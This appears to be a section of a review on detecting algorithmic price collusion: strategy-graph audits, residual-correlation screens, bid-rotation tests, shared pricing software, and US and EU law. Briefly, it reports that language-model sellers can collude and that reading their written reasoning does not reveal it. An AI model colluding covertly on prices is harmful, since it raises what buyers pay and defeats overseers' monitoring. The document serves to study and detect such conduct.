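A log shows how a seller behaved in the situations that occurred. If sellers rarely undercut each other, it contains little evidence of what would happen if one did. An investigator with access to the sellers' software can test this directly by running it with a simulated price cut.

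Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, propose freezing each seller's software so that it stops learning, then recording the price it would charge after every possible pair of last prices. The results form a map with an arrow from each price pair to the pair that would follow it. Following the arrows eventually leads to a single pair that repeats or to a repeating cycle of pairs.

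With two sellers and three possible prices, there are nine possible pairs of prices. In a simple competitive market, all nine lead straight to the pair of low prices, which then repeats. In a collusive market, the pair of high prices repeats, and almost every other pair leads to a punishment round of low prices and then back to the high ones.

| Feature of the map | Competitive example | Collusive example |
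|---|---|---|
| Situations that lead straight to the repeating pair | 9 | 2 |
| Largest number of return paths through any one other situation | 1 | 8 |

Eschenbaum and Meylahn calculated both features for 1,800 pairs of Q-learning sellers with 15 possible prices. The sellers' profit gain had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of return paths through the busiest situation and −0.67 with the number of situations leading straight to the repeating prices. The signs were the same with a second learning algorithm and when the researchers matched sellers that had trained separately.

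These correlations are useful but far from conclusive. A correlation of 0.67 accounts for only about 45% of the variation in profit gain, and no established threshold separates collusion from competition. The map also omits prices, so it can't show whether the repeating price is high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results raise a further doubt, because software can return to a high price after a period of low ones without having learned to deter cheating.

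The method misses sellers that would punish undercutting forever. After a single price cut, they never return to the high price, so most of the map leads to low prices and looks competitive. In the three-price market, 28 of the 101 possible equilibria looked competitive, and 27 of those included a high price sustained by the threat of permanent punishment. Learning algorithms rarely ended up with such strategies in the experiments.

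There can also be too many questions to ask. Two sellers that each choose among 15 prices and remember one round can face 225 situations. Four sellers that remember two rounds can face about 2.6 billion. The investigator would then have to ask about a sample and might miss the situations that trigger punishment. The investigator also needs to confirm that the copy under test is the software the seller uses.

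The method suits language-model sellers poorly because they can give different answers to the same question and may read a long price history. An investigator could show them invented histories and ask each question many times, but would get a set of probabilities instead of a simple map. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, conclude from tests of nine language models that reading the agents' written reasoning is not enough to detect collusion.

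### Comparing pairs of sellers

A test of one seller's prices misses coordination that is visible only across sellers. An investigator can look for it by removing the part of each price that costs and other shared information explain, then checking whether the residuals are related across sellers. Bajari and Ye did this with highway bids.

Investigators can also compare decisions other than prices. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari report that in the Ohio school milk case, some dairies' choices about whether to bid were too closely related to be independent. They also describe a test of whether two firms' bids respond to costs in the same way. Among the 11 largest highway contractors in Bajari and Ye's study, the only firms to fail this test were two that the authorities had recently punished for bid rigging.

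Sellers taking turns winning can be a sign of collusion, but costs can also explain the pattern. A builder that has just won a contract may be too busy to bid low for the next one. Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, therefore compare only winners and losers whose bids were almost equal. If the firms were competing, these close wins should be nearly random, so they should not systematically go to the firm whose turn it was.

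Forty sellers form 780 pairs, so a test at the 5% level would flag about 39 pairs by chance. A stricter threshold would help only if ordinary sellers are close to independent.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, measured how closely language-model bidders and real bidders resemble one another. They ran 20 language models in simulated auctions, each with three different prompts. After accounting for the information all bidders could see, they found an average residual correlation of 0.053 between two deployments of the same model and 0.0001 between deployments of different models. Sharing a model therefore made bids slightly more alike, even when the prompts differed.

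Real bidders were much more alike than that. Xu and colleagues studied 24 days of auctions in which firms bid for the right to assemble the next block of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Ordinary pairs of bidders were so alike that a screen with a 5% false-positive rate needed a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. The threshold is 0.50 if the researchers were right to exclude pairs that bid at almost the same moment, which they assumed shared infrastructure. The language models did not bid in these auctions, but a correlation of 0.053 would be far too small to notice in a market like this.

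### One owner or one supplier

Some businesses bid on Ethereum under several names, which is lawful. Xu and colleagues traced 40 bidding identities active on one day to 23 operators. The Herfindahl index, which Stigler used to measure concentration, rose from 0.066 to 0.228 when they counted operators instead of identities.

If one firm runs three of the ten accounts that sell a cable, a pairwise test is likely to flag those three first. Their prices move together because one owner sets them, so they are not colluding in the usual sense. But buyers have only eight independent sellers to choose from, so a screen based on ten sellers will overestimate the expected competition. The platform can check for common ownership using registration and payment records, which outsiders don't have.

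Sellers with different owners may rent the same pricing software. Their residuals could then move together because the software responds to the same news in the same way for every client, because it uses one client's private data to set another's price, or because the clients have agreed to follow its recommendations. The prices could look identical in all three cases, although the legal consequences differ.

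If the platform knows which software each seller uses, it can look at what happens when a seller changes software supplier. If a shop's prices begin to move with those of the new supplier's other clients in the week it switches, and its margin rises without any change in cost, that would be good evidence that the software affected its prices. It would not show whether the supplier pooled private data, which an investigator would have to learn from the supplier's code, contracts or records. The question also matters outside online shops. Eschenbaum and Meylahn cite a study that links shared rental-pricing software to higher rents in American apartment markets during economic recoveries.

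### What does a positive result prove in law?

In the United States, a positive result on any of these tests can be evidence of an agreement but does not prove one. In a 1993 case, the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Courts can infer an agreement from parallel conduct only if further evidence tends to rule out independent decisions. Chassang and colleagues say their test can't distinguish tacit collusion from an explicit agreement, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn say theirs can't identify an agreement at all.

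Courts are cautious partly because they would struggle to write an order against tacit collusion. In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, asked how a court could tell a firm to set its prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. The regret audit offers an answer because it measures whether a seller has set its prices that way. Hartline and colleagues propose changing the law to require pricing algorithms to pass the audit, so that failing it would itself be an offence. Where the seller's costs are uncertain, they would add a fuller investigation of what costs are reasonable.

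A positive result is more useful at the start of a lawsuit. Since the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Twombly*, a plaintiff must allege facts that make an agreement plausible before getting the defendants' internal documents. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari say screens can be used at this stage. A sudden change in margins on the day several sellers adopted the same software could help a plaintiff meet the requirement.

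Sellers' use of the same pricing software does not by itself establish a restraint on competition. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, decided in August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled against hotel guests who had sued several Las Vegas hotels over their pricing software. The hotels had licensed the software separately and could reject its recommendations, and the claim before the court did not depend on their sharing confidential data. A strong correlation between two hotels' prices would not have established the restraint that was missing.

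The US Justice Department's case against the rental software company RealPage was different because it alleged that landlords shared confidential information through the software. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would stop RealPage from using competitors' private data to set current rents and from training its models on data less than a year old. A settlement does not establish that the company broke the law, but this one shows why an investigator would want to know what data the software used, as well as how prices moved.

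California is one of two states that have changed their own laws. Since January 2026, it has banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing anyone into adopting the price such an algorithm recommends. The law, AB 325, also makes it easier to bring a case under the state's antitrust act. A complaint must still make a conspiracy plausible, but it no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. A pairwise test could therefore carry more weight at the complaint stage in California than in a federal case, although the plaintiff must still prove the conspiracy or coercion later.

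New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to rented housing. It bans landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that combines data from several landlords and recommends what to charge. Under this law, proof that a landlord used such software matters more than any statistical test of the landlord's rents.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans explicit agreements not to compete, and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, even without a full agreement. Firms are still allowed to observe their rivals and adapt to them independently. In the 1993 *Wood Pulp* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. The tests in this section rarely rule out every other explanation, because mistakes, shared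 software or wrong assumptions about costs can also produce a positive result.

The court's 2016 *Eturas* decision suggests also checking a platform's records for evidence that sellers knew about a proposed restriction. Lithuanian travel agencies used a common booking system, whose administrator sent them a message announcing a limit on discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting, but that sending the message did not by itself prove they knew of it. In such a case, a record that a seller opened the message could be stronger evidence than years of matching prices.
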